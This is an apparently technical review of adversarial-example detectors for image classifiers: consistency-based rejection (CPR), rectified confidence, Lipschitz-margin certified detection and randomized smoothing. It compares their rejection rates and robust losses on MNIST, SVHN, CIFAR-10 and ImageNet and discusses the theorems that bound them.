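The 3% estimate is based on groups of equal size. If the detector flags 96 of 100 targets and its precision is 97%, it also flags about three of 100 harmless images. The accuracy would then be about 96.5%, which is close to the published figure but would be the same whichever group was noisy.

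The researchers' conclusion fits the first row. If that reading is right, the detector tolerates this noise very well, because its results for PGD also imply that it rejects about 3% of clean images. But the second reading is possible because the researchers count several often harmless changes as attacks in other experiments. The detector flagged 73% of blurred images, 96% of images with five randomly altered pixels and 95% of images rotated by 8 degrees, and they count all of these rejections as successes. Some may have prevented errors, since the classifier called one blurred car a truck.

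Kaul and colleagues also don't report the severity of the noise, which greatly affected the layer-consistency detector's rejection rate. They give no results for CIFAR-C's other corruptions, such as blur and JPEG compression. The 96.43% is therefore not evidence that the detector tolerates noise. To show that, they would need to report the share of correctly classified noisy images it rejects at each severity, with the threshold set on clean images.

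## Rejecting only images near the decision boundary

A detector can ignore most random noise if it measures how close an image is to changing class, instead of how unusual the image looks. Chen and colleagues, who object to scoring rules that let a system reject slightly changed images without penalty, built such a detector. Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), searches for a nearby image that the classifier puts in a different class and rejects the input if it finds one.

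### The search

CPR in effect attacks its own input:

1. The classifier assigns the input x to a class y.
2. Starting from x, the system takes a fixed number of PGD steps to make y less likely, changing no pixel value by more than a limit called the consistency radius.
3. The classifier labels the resulting image. If the label is still y, the system returns y. Otherwise it rejects x.

On MNIST the radius is 0.1, and the search takes 20 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the radius is 0.0055 (about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale), and the search takes 10 steps of 0.001. Chen and colleagues chose these radii to reject about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets.

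Random noise should cause few rejections because, as the first section explained, very little of it points in the direction that would change the label. If the boundary is flat and all d pixel values matter equally, noise spread evenly between −e and e changes an image's L-infinity distance from the boundary by about e/√(3d), which is e/96 for a CIFAR-10 image. The noise in the 2017 ensemble test, with e = 0.02, would change the distance by about 0.0002, a small fraction of the radius. Real boundaries curve and depend on some pixels more than others, so the effect could be larger. Chen and colleagues tested attacks but not random noise.

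### A limit on the errors

Let ε be the largest change an attacker can make, and write the consistency radius as δε. A second fraction, α, determines which rejections count as errors. An image fails the test if either of these is possible:

- a change of up to αε makes the system reject or mislabel the image;
- a change of up to ε makes the system accept the image with a wrong label.

Chen and colleagues prove that

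**share of images that fail ≤ robust error of the base classifier at size max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}**

The base classifier is the classifier without a detector. Its robust error at a given size is the share of images it can be made to mislabel by a change of up to that size. The theorem assumes that the search always finds a nearby point with a different label if one exists.

The proof takes the two kinds of failure in turn:

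1. Suppose the system rejects a point x′ within αε of the original image. Some point within δε of x′ must have a different label. The two labels can't both be right, so the base classifier makes a mistake within (α + δ)ε of the original. If the system instead accepts x′ and mislabels it, the mistake is even closer, within αε.
2. Suppose the system accepts a point x″ within ε of the original and gives it a wrong label. Every point within δε of x″ must have the same wrong label. Moving from x″ towards the original by δε therefore leads to a mislabelled point at most (1 − δ)ε from the original.

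Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but neither step depends on the number of classes. They also show that for any α, there are data on which no system can do better than this limit.

A larger radius stops more of the strongest attacks but makes the system reject smaller changes. The two sizes in the theorem are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2. If only the rejection of clean images counts as an error, α is 0 and the best δ is one half. Tramèr (2021) had already proved this case in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

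Tramèr also proved the reverse, that anyone with a detector that handles attacks of size ε could build an equally robust classifier for attacks of half that size, although the classifier would be impractically slow. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, which is a reason to doubt those results. CPR passes this check. It withstands attacks of 8/255 on 57% of CIFAR-10 images, which implies a classifier with 57% accuracy under attacks of 4/255. The best classifier that Tramèr cites, trained without extra data, reached about 79%.

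### When every image has room to spare

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the base classifier labels every clean image correctly and every image is at least ¾ε from the boundary. They set δ to ¼, so the system rejects anything within ¼ε of the boundary.

A change of up to ½ε leaves an image at least ¼ε from the boundary, so the system accepts it and labels it correctly. A larger change may take the image across the boundary, but by no more than ¼ε, so the system rejects it for being too close. The system therefore never accepts a mislabeled image and rejects only images changed by more than ½ε. Without the detector, an attacker could make the classifier mislabel every image between ¾ε and ε from the boundary.

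One of the MNIST tests has the same proportions. The attacks change pixel values by up to 0.4, the classifier was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3, and the consistency radius is 0.1.

### Results against other methods

Chen and colleagues used base classifiers trained with either adversarial training or TRADES. Adversarial training uses attacked images with their correct labels, and TRADES is a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions under attack. Training used attacks of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. The tests used 1,000 images per dataset, with attacks of those sizes and larger ones of 0.4 on MNIST and 16/255 on the others.

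The attacks were tailored to each method. Some were designed to make the system accept a wrong label, and others to make it reject a slightly changed image. On CIFAR-10, the version of CPR with ordinary adversarial training withstood AutoAttack on 60.7% of images but withstood the best tailored attack on only 57.4%.

The total robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause on each image, averaged over all images. Accepting a wrong label gives a loss of 1, and rejecting an image gives a loss between 0 and 1, depending on how much the image has changed. The table shows results for two rejection losses. The first is 1 for changes of up to a tenth of the maximum and 0 for larger ones. The second is (1 − r/ε)² for a change of size r, where ε is the maximum, so rejecting an image changed by half the maximum gives a loss of 0.25. Each entry is the result for the better of the two CPR versions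 or the best of five other methods.

| Dataset and attack size | Small changes charged: best other | Small changes charged: CPR | Gradual charge: best other | Gradual charge: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.098 | 0.955 | 0.187 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.472 | 0.380 | 0.475 | 0.390 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.438 |
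| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.787 |

CPR has the lowest loss in every setting except MNIST at 0.3 with the gradual charge. Its advantage is largest on MNIST at 0.4, where both base classifiers fail on every image without a detector. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, CPR still fails on more than three-quarters of images.

Penalizing the rejection of slightly changed images barely affects CPR. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4, CPR with ordinary adversarial training has a loss of 0.096 when only rejections of clean images are penalized, and 0.097 when rejecting images changed by up to 0.02 also carries a penalty of 1. The same added penalty raises the loss from 0.245 to 0.994 for confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains a classifier to be unsure about attacked images and rejects inputs with low confidence.

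The theorem predicts this stability because, with these proportions, its upper limit on the error stays the same until rejecting images changed by more than 0.2 counts as an error. The limit is the base classifier's robust error at 0.3, which AutoAttack measured at 15.3% for ordinary adversarial training and 10.7% for TRADES. CPR's error is 9.6% with ordinary adversarial training, which is within the limit, but 13.3% with TRADES, which is above it. Either the search missed some nearby points with a different label, or AutoAttack missed some of the base classifier's errors.

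These results also put an upper limit on the harm from random noise, because the worst change of a given size is at least as damaging as a random one. In the MNIST test at 0.3, the loss is 0.043 when rejecting an image changed by up to 0.06 counts as a loss of 1. If the attacks found every weak point, noise of up to 0.06 makes CPR reject or mislabel at most 4.3% of images. The 2017 ensemble rejected 30.4% of noisy MNIST images, though with noise of up to 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the same limit is 43% for noise of up to 1.6/255, which is too loose to be useful. Most of that 43% comes from images that a full-strength attack can mislabel.

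### What the method costs

CPR does badly when rejecting images with large changes also carries a high penalty. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, the gradual penalty gives CPR a loss of 0.133 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.130 with TRADES, compared with 0.075 for a TRADES classifier with a simple confidence threshold. If the penalty falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the change grows, so that it is 0.5 at half the maximum change, CPR's losses rise to 0.295 and 0.292, compared with 0.095 for the threshold classifier.

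The next table shows the share of images that withstand attacks of size 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. The last column counts every rejection as an error. Its figures are upper limits because they reflect only the strongest single attack among those designed to cause a rejection.

| Dataset and training | No detector | CPR, rejecting changed images is free | CPR, every rejection is an error |
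|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 84.7% | 96.1% | 12.3% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3% | 95.8% | 0.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 45.1% | 55.8% | 42.6% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 52.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 47.6% | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7% | 57.1% | 45.9% |

The collapse on MNIST occurs because a change of 0.3 can bring any image within 0.1 of a decision boundary, where CPR rejects it. Every image is within 0.4 of a boundary, since the base classifiers fail on all of them when changes of that size are allowed. An operator who considers a rejection as bad as a wrong answer would do better without the detector, especially on MNIST.

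CPR also rejects clean images. With the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, it rejected 9.6% of them, and the classifier was correct on 89.1% of the rest. This means 80.5% of all clean images were accepted and classified correctly, down from 84.8% classified correctly without the detector. The system lost 4.3 percentage points of correct answers and avoided 5.3 points of errors. It therefore lost fewer than one correct answer per error avoided, compared with three for the layer-consistency detector, but this classifier also makes many more errors to catch.

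Robust training lowers clean accuracy more than the rejections do. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured 95.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training and 82.7% with adversarial training, using the same type of network. CPR can't easily avoid this loss, because an ordinary classifier has boundaries so close to most images that all but the smallest radius would cause it to reject large numbers of them. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that robust training also helps a detector with a related margin score.

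The search also slows every prediction. An ordinary classifier runs one forward pass per image. CPR runs 12 forward and 10 backward passes per image on CIFAR-10, and 22 forward and 20 backward passes on MNIST.

### Two coupled confidence scores

Pang and colleagues propose a way to reject probable mistakes that needs no search, so it takes less computation. They pair ordinary confidence with true confidence, the probability the network gives to the correct class.

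When confidence is above ½, true confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. For a right answer, true confidence equals confidence, so it is also above ½. For a wrong answer, true confidence is below ½, because the correct class has at most the remaining probability.

A system in use doesn't know the correct class, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate the ratio of true confidence to confidence. Multiplying confidence c by this estimate A gives the rectified confidence:

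**R = c × A**

The ideal A is 1 for a right answer. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and c is above 1/(2 − ξ), the separation at ½ still holds:

- For a right answer, R ≥ c × (1 − ξ/2), which is above ½.
- For a wrong answer, R ≤ (1 − c) + c × ξ/2 = 1 − c × (1 − ξ/2), which is below ½.

With ξ = 0.2, for example, the guarantee covers images with confidence above 0.56. But measuring ξ for a new image requires knowing its correct class, so an operator can't tell which images the guarantee covers.

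In practice, rectified confidence was only slightly better than plain confidence. Pang and colleagues set thresholds to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images, then attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 10-step PGD. Accuracy on accepted images was 57.2% with plain confidence and 58.4% with rectified confidence. It would have been 88.8% with true confidence, which requires the correct label, so the extra network achieved little of the possible gain.

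On CIFAR-10 images with corruptions other than noise, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, rectifying a TRADES classifier's confidence raised its accuracy on accepted images by at most 2.6 percentage points. Pang and colleagues don't report how many correctly classified corrupted images a threshold set on clean images would reject.

Chen and colleagues compared CPR with five methods, including rectified confidence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when only rejections of clean images were penalized, rectified confidence had a loss of 0.512, compared with 0.500 for plain confidence and 0.433 for CPR with the same kind of adversarial training. On MNIST at 0.3 with the gradual penalty, rectified confidence beat CPR, with a loss of 0.107 against 0.133. It may therefore suit an operator who has little computing time and considers all rejections harmful, but a plain confidence threshold did even better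 in that test.

### Later work on rejection under attack

Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, use a fixed penalty rather than one that varies with the size of the change. The penalty is 1 for accepting a wrong answer and d, which is less than ½, for rejecting an image, even a clean one. This penalty is hard to minimise directly in training because it jumps between values, so designers use a smoother substitute. Shah and colleagues prove that the usual substitutes, differentiable convex functions, can lead to the wrong solution even for linear classifiers with two classes.

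They propose two non-convex substitutes and test them on synthetic two-dimensional data. With the rejection penalty set at d = 0.2, one classifier rejected every input, for an average penalty of 0.2. A fixed low penalty can therefore favor a system that never answers, whereas Chen and colleagues set the penalty for rejecting a clean image at 1. The experiment is otherwise weak evidence, because the classifiers that did answer were right about half the time at best, no better than guessing between two classes.

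*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) studies systems that can pass an input to an expert instead of refusing it. It presents two attacks on the decision to defer and a training method, SARD, that resists them.

Adversarial training can make a classifier more resistant to attacks without making it better at rejecting unreliable answers. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six established methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Some made classifiers more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their answers by reliability. With three strong methods, limiting errors to 5% under AutoAttack meant accepting only 18% to 26% of the images.

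Their own method trains the network to assign each class i non-negative evidence eᵢ. The probability of class i is (eᵢ + 1) divided by the sum of (eⱼ + 1) over all classes j. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and no evidence gives one third each. The system rejects images whose probabilities are too evenly spread. During training, an attack searches for the small change to an image that most alters the evidence, and the loss penalises that alteration. This should keep confidence steady when a change doesn't affect the label.

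With basic data augmentation, the method labelled 79.9% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 76.7% for the best established method. Averaged over all thresholds, it accepted and mislabelled 4.6% of corrupted images, against 5.6% for the best competitor on that measure. Sournac and colleagues don't vary the penalty for a rejection with the size of the change to the image, so their results can't be compared directly with CPR's.

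## Detectors guaranteed to catch every small attack

CPR searches for a nearby image with a different label, but it can miss one. A detector with a guarantee instead calculates how close such an image could be, and rejects any input for which it can't rule out an attack up to a chosen size. It also rejects many clean images, and rejects more of them as the chosen size increases. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured this increase for several classifiers. One of their detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and attacks of L2 size up to 0.5.

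### The margin bound

An image's margin is the gap between the network's highest class output and its second highest. Outputs of 4, 1 and 0 give a margin of 3.

The L2 distance between the outputs for any two images is at most the Lipschitz constant L times the L2 distance between the images. With L = 1, moving an image by 0.5 moves its outputs by at most 0.5.

Suppose an attack of size e turns an image that the network calls a cat into one that it calls a dog.

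1. The clean image's margin is at most its "cat" output minus its "dog" output. The attacked image's margin is at most its "dog" output minus its "cat" output.
2. The two margins therefore add up to at most a + b, where a is the rise in the "dog" output and b is the fall in the "cat" output.
3. The Lipschitz constant keeps a² + b² at or below (L × e)². For a fixed sum of squares, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, so it is at most √2 × L × e.

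This gives the bound:

**margin of attacked image ≤ √2 × L × e − margin of clean image**

A detector in use receives only one image, so it can't measure the clean margin, which could be as low as zero. To guarantee that it catches every small attack, it must therefore reject every image with a margin of √2 × L × e or less. For L = 1 and e = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.707.

Most attacks reach margins well below that. For example, an attack on an image with a clean margin of 0.5 can reach at most 0.207. But to catch attacks on images that were almost on the boundary, the detector must also reject clean images with margins between 0.207 and 0.707.

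### Promised attack size and actual noise

The promised size e is a setting, so raising it increases rejections even if every image is clean. Separately, noise can lower an image's margin without changing the cut-off. The table shows two invented photographs that the classifier labels correctly with and without noise. L is again 1.

| Image | Margin | e = 0.1 (cut-off 0.14) | e = 0.5 (cut-off 0.71) | e = 1 (cut-off 1.41) |
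|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph, clean | 0.90 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| First photograph, noisy | 0.65 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Second photograph, clean | 1.50 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Second photograph, noisy | 1.25 | Accept | Accept | Reject |

It is harder to say how far real noise lowers the margin. With L = 1, the worst change of the same length as the noise in the 2017 ensemble test (0.64) lowers the margin by 0.91. But only a small part of random noise lies along any one direction, so if the outputs changed linearly with the image, that noise would typically shift the margin by 0.016 or less. In a real network, the drop could be larger. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied the attack size their detector is guaranteed to catch but tested no noisy images, so their results can't be compared with the layer-consistency detector's results at rising noise levels.

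The guarantee still applies to noisy photographs. If an attacker alters one, only the attacker's change counts towards e. If noise of size e or less changes the label by itself, the detector usefully rejects the image.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The full guarantee needs a valid L for the whole network. For standard networks, the values of L that anyone can calculate are too high to be useful. Designers can instead build a network with a known L, such as SortNet, whose L is 1. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues applied the cut-off to SortNet and caught every attack, as the bound requires. The detector rejected 10.5% of clean images at a guaranteed attack size of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.

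The paper presents this as a large improvement on an older rule, which rejects an image if its certified radius, a distance within which the label provably can't change, is below e. That rule rejected 86.0% of clean images at 0.5. But by the paper's formula, the radius is the margin divided by √2 × L, so the two rules should be the same test. The paper doesn't explain why their results differ. The older rule may have used a more cautious constant.

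Papers on robust classifiers report certified accuracy, the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least e. These are exactly the correctly labelled images that a guaranteed detector accepts, so certified accuracy is also the share of correct answers that remain after detection. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an earlier CIFAR-10 network, AOL, with 71.6% accuracy on clean images and certified accuracies of 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0% at sizes of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A detector guaranteed to catch attacks of up to 0.42 would therefore reduce the share of correct answers by 22.6 percentage points, on top of the accuracy already lost to the network's restricted design.

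### Guarantees from a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without a known L. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and return the most common class. If that class wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the result of the vote can't change within an L2 distance of

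**R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)**

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 when p is 90% and 0.58 when p is 99%.

A system that uses the vote may reject an image for two reasons. One is that the vote is too close to call. A 60–40 split among 100 copies could easily be chance, but the same split among 10,000 could not. When Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong winner, their system declined to answer for 12% of ImageNet images using 100 copies of each, 4% using 1,000 and 1% using 10,000. More computation therefore removes most of these rejections. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could bring these rejections back by pushing the vote close to even.

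The other reason for rejecting harmless images is the guarantee to catch every small attack, which requires rejecting every image whose certified radius is below e. More computation does less to reduce these rejections. In the ImageNet tests, with the σ best suited to a radius of 0.5, the vote was right for 67% of clean images but both right and certified to that radius for only 49%. At a radius of 1, the figures were 57% and 37%, and at 2 they were 57% and 19%.

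Light noise should have little effect on this rule, for the same reason it should have little effect on CPR. Neither paper tested this with a rejection rule.

### Two detectors for ordinary classifiers

For standard networks, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replace L with an estimate made separately for each image. Their first detector starts from the input z and takes ten attack steps, staying within distance e, to reach a second image z′. It measures both margins q relative to the class predicted for z, so q(z′) is negative if the label has changed. It then calculates

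**L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 × e)**

and rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 × L′ × e. The right-hand side equals q(z) − q(z′), so the rule reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector rejects an image when its search finds a different label within distance e. This is the same kind of uncertified boundary test as CPR, with L2 distance and a radius equal to the whole promised size.

The second detector also moves from z towards a nearby point with a larger margin, called the local centroid. It rejects z if the centroid is too far from z relative to the centroid's margin. It rejects every image for which the search finds a different label, and a few others, so the two detectors have similar rejection rates.

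On CIFAR-10, both detectors caught every attack made with the basic iterative method, but this doesn't guarantee that they will catch the next one. A rejection counts as certified only if L′ was at least as large as the bound needed for that attack. At a promised size of 0.1, 75% of the attacks met this condition with the second detector. Checking this condition requires the original clean image, so an operator can't tell which rejections are certified.

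A more thorough estimate of L′ raised the certified share from 75% to 89.5%, but the detector then rejected another 2% of clean images. Against an attack designed to push images as deep as possible into the wrong class, the certified share was only 8.5% with the basic estimate and 77.5% with the thorough one. The detector still caught all these attacks on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet fewer than 1% of attempts fooled both the classifier and the second detector. But this attack didn't target the detector's search, which is the obvious weak point.

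*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a guarantee that falls between certified and observed detection in strength. It uses slow certificates to calibrate a faster test, limiting how often the test approves an input that isn't robust. The limit holds on average over future inputs, not for each one.

### Clean images rejected at each promised size

The table shows the share of clean images rejected. "Practical" is the detector with the local centroid. "Smoothing" rejects images with a radius below e, using σ = 0.25 and 512 noisy copies. LeNet-5, VGG16 and ResNet are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

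| Classifier | Detector | e = 0.1 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | Practical | 1.0% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | Smoothing | 4.0% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Practical | 29.9% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Smoothing | 60.2% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 trained on noise | Practical | 13.8% | 35.4% | 51.5% | – |
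| CIFAR-10, VGG16 trained on noise | Smoothing | 21.4% | 43.8% | 65.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 trained on attacks | Practical | 7.6% | 20.0% | 32.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Practical | 29.7% | 75.1% | 91.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, SortNet | Full guarantee | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SortNet | Practical | 10.1% | 25.8% | 40.7% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Practical | 9.4% | 23.7% | 32.8% | 53.5% |
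| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Smoothing | 17.0% | 36.0% | 51.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Practical | 3.6% | 8.2% | 15.4% | 26.6% |

The 3.6% for ViT-B/16 is the best ImageNet result, but the guarantee behind it covers only very small changes. A change of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224-pixel photograph alters each colour value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale, while a change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 2.3 steps. The ImageNet rates therefore don't show that guarantees are easier to provide for large photographs.

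These rates include images that the classifier gets wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many correct answers each detector loses. This hardly matters for the ordinary VGG16 at 0.5, because at most 6.4% of clean images get any answer.

A detector without such a guarantee can reject far fewer clean images. ContraNet, which checks whether an image matches a reconstruction based on its predicted class, rejected 9.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images and caught 85.0% of attacks of size 0.5. CTT, an earlier method, instead has a guarantee meant to protect clean images from rejection. On CIFAR-10, its two settings rejected 6.4% and 3.0% of clean images, but caught only 70.3% and 49.9% of PGD attacks of size 0.02. The practical detector caught all of those attacks and rejected 6.0% of clean images.

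The comparison is too harsh on smoothing because it used a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues train theirs on such images because an ordinary classifier may not recognise the noisy copies that smoothing gives it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also reports that certified accuracy drops sharply without this training. When VGG16 was trained on noise, smoothing's rejection rate at 0.1 fell from 60.2% to 21.4%, though the practical detector still rejected fewer images.

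The number of copies also limits the radius the system can certify, because even if all 512 copies get the same label, other copies might not. At the 0.1% error rate that Cohen and colleagues used, the system can certify a radius of at most 0.55, so it should reject every image if the promised size is larger. This probably explains the 100% rejection rate for ResNet-50 at a promised size of 1. With 100,000 copies, the limit would still be only about 0.95. ResNet-50's rejection rate with smoothing also fell from 68% at a promised size of 0.4 to 51% at 0.5, which is odd because a larger promise can't reduce rejections if the images and their radii stay the same.

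Smoothing caught only 53.0% of attacks on the ordinary VGG16 at 0.1, but the test counted any attack that changed VGG16's own label. If smoothing accepts an attacked image, the vote must give it the same label as the original, barring a sampling error. These misses would therefore not harm a system that uses the vote's label as its answer.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training with L2 attacks of size 0.5 cut the practical detector's rejection rate for VGG16 from 93.6% to 32.2% at the same guaranteed attack size. The detector still caught 99.6% of PGD attacks. The training moves clean images away from the decision boundary, so fewer of them are within 0.5 of an image that the classifier labels differently.

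Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't report the trained classifier's accuracy on clean images, so we don't know how much accuracy the training loses. The best available guide is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares published robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On clean images, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers designed to resist L2 attacks of size 0.5 were on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. For the nine compared with a network of exactly the same design, the average loss was 4.0 points and the range was 0.8 to 7.0.

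VGG16 may have lost more or less than that. But the share of clean images that get an answer rose from 6.4% to 67.8%, so even a 7-point loss would be small by comparison for an operator who needs this guarantee. An operator without a detector would have no gain on clean images to offset the loss.

### What robust detection implies about classification

As the previous section mentioned, Tramèr proved that a detector robust to attacks of size e can be turned into a classifier robust to attacks of half that size. Robust here follows the forgiving rule from the first section: the system must label the clean image correctly, and may reject but never mislabel a version changed by up to e. The classifier works like this:

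1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search within e/2 of the input for an image that it accepts, and return that image's label.

If the attack moved the image by at most e/2, the search will succeed, because the clean original is within e/2 of the attacked image and the detector accepts it. Any other image within e/2 of the attacked one is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from the original, so if the detector accepts it, the label is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier is impractically slow because searching all the images within e/2 is intractable for a deep network.

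Because Tramèr counts the rejection of a clean image as an error, the result means that no detector can combine few false alarms with strong protection unless an equally good classifier exists for attacks half as large. Certified systems fit this limit closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy for pixel changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector with 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

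But the theorem doesn't make the rejection rates in the table inevitable. The detector in its converse, which matches CPR with a radius of half the attack size e, rejects an image only if a different label lies within that radius, whereas Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use the full e. The margin bound shows why half can be enough. Suppose the cut-off is √2 × L × e/2 and a clean image passes it. An attack of size e that changes the label can reach a margin of at most √2 × L × e minus the clean image's margin. Since the clean image's margin is above the cut-off, the attacked image's margin is below it, and the detector rejects the attacked image.

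On SortNet, the cut-off for a promised size of 0.3 rejects 31.5% of clean images. It also catches every attack of up to 0.6 that starts from one of the other 68.5%. The operator gives up protection against attacks that start from the rejected images, and some of those attacks could end with an accepted wrong label. The full promise matters when an attacker can choose any starting image.

Tramèr's result does not limit how often a detector rejects noisy images, because the forgiving rule never counts rejecting them as an error. The slow classifier could correctly label any noisy image within e/2 of its original, so rejecting such an image is never necessary in principle, though it may be in practice because the search takes too long.

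Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, account for computing limits. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that answers attacks correctly or flags them at an unusual rate, or a single attack that fools every defender whose resources are less than roughly the square root of the attacker's. Their definition compares attacks with natural inputs, so it limits false alarms on noisy photographs only if the natural inputs include such photographs.
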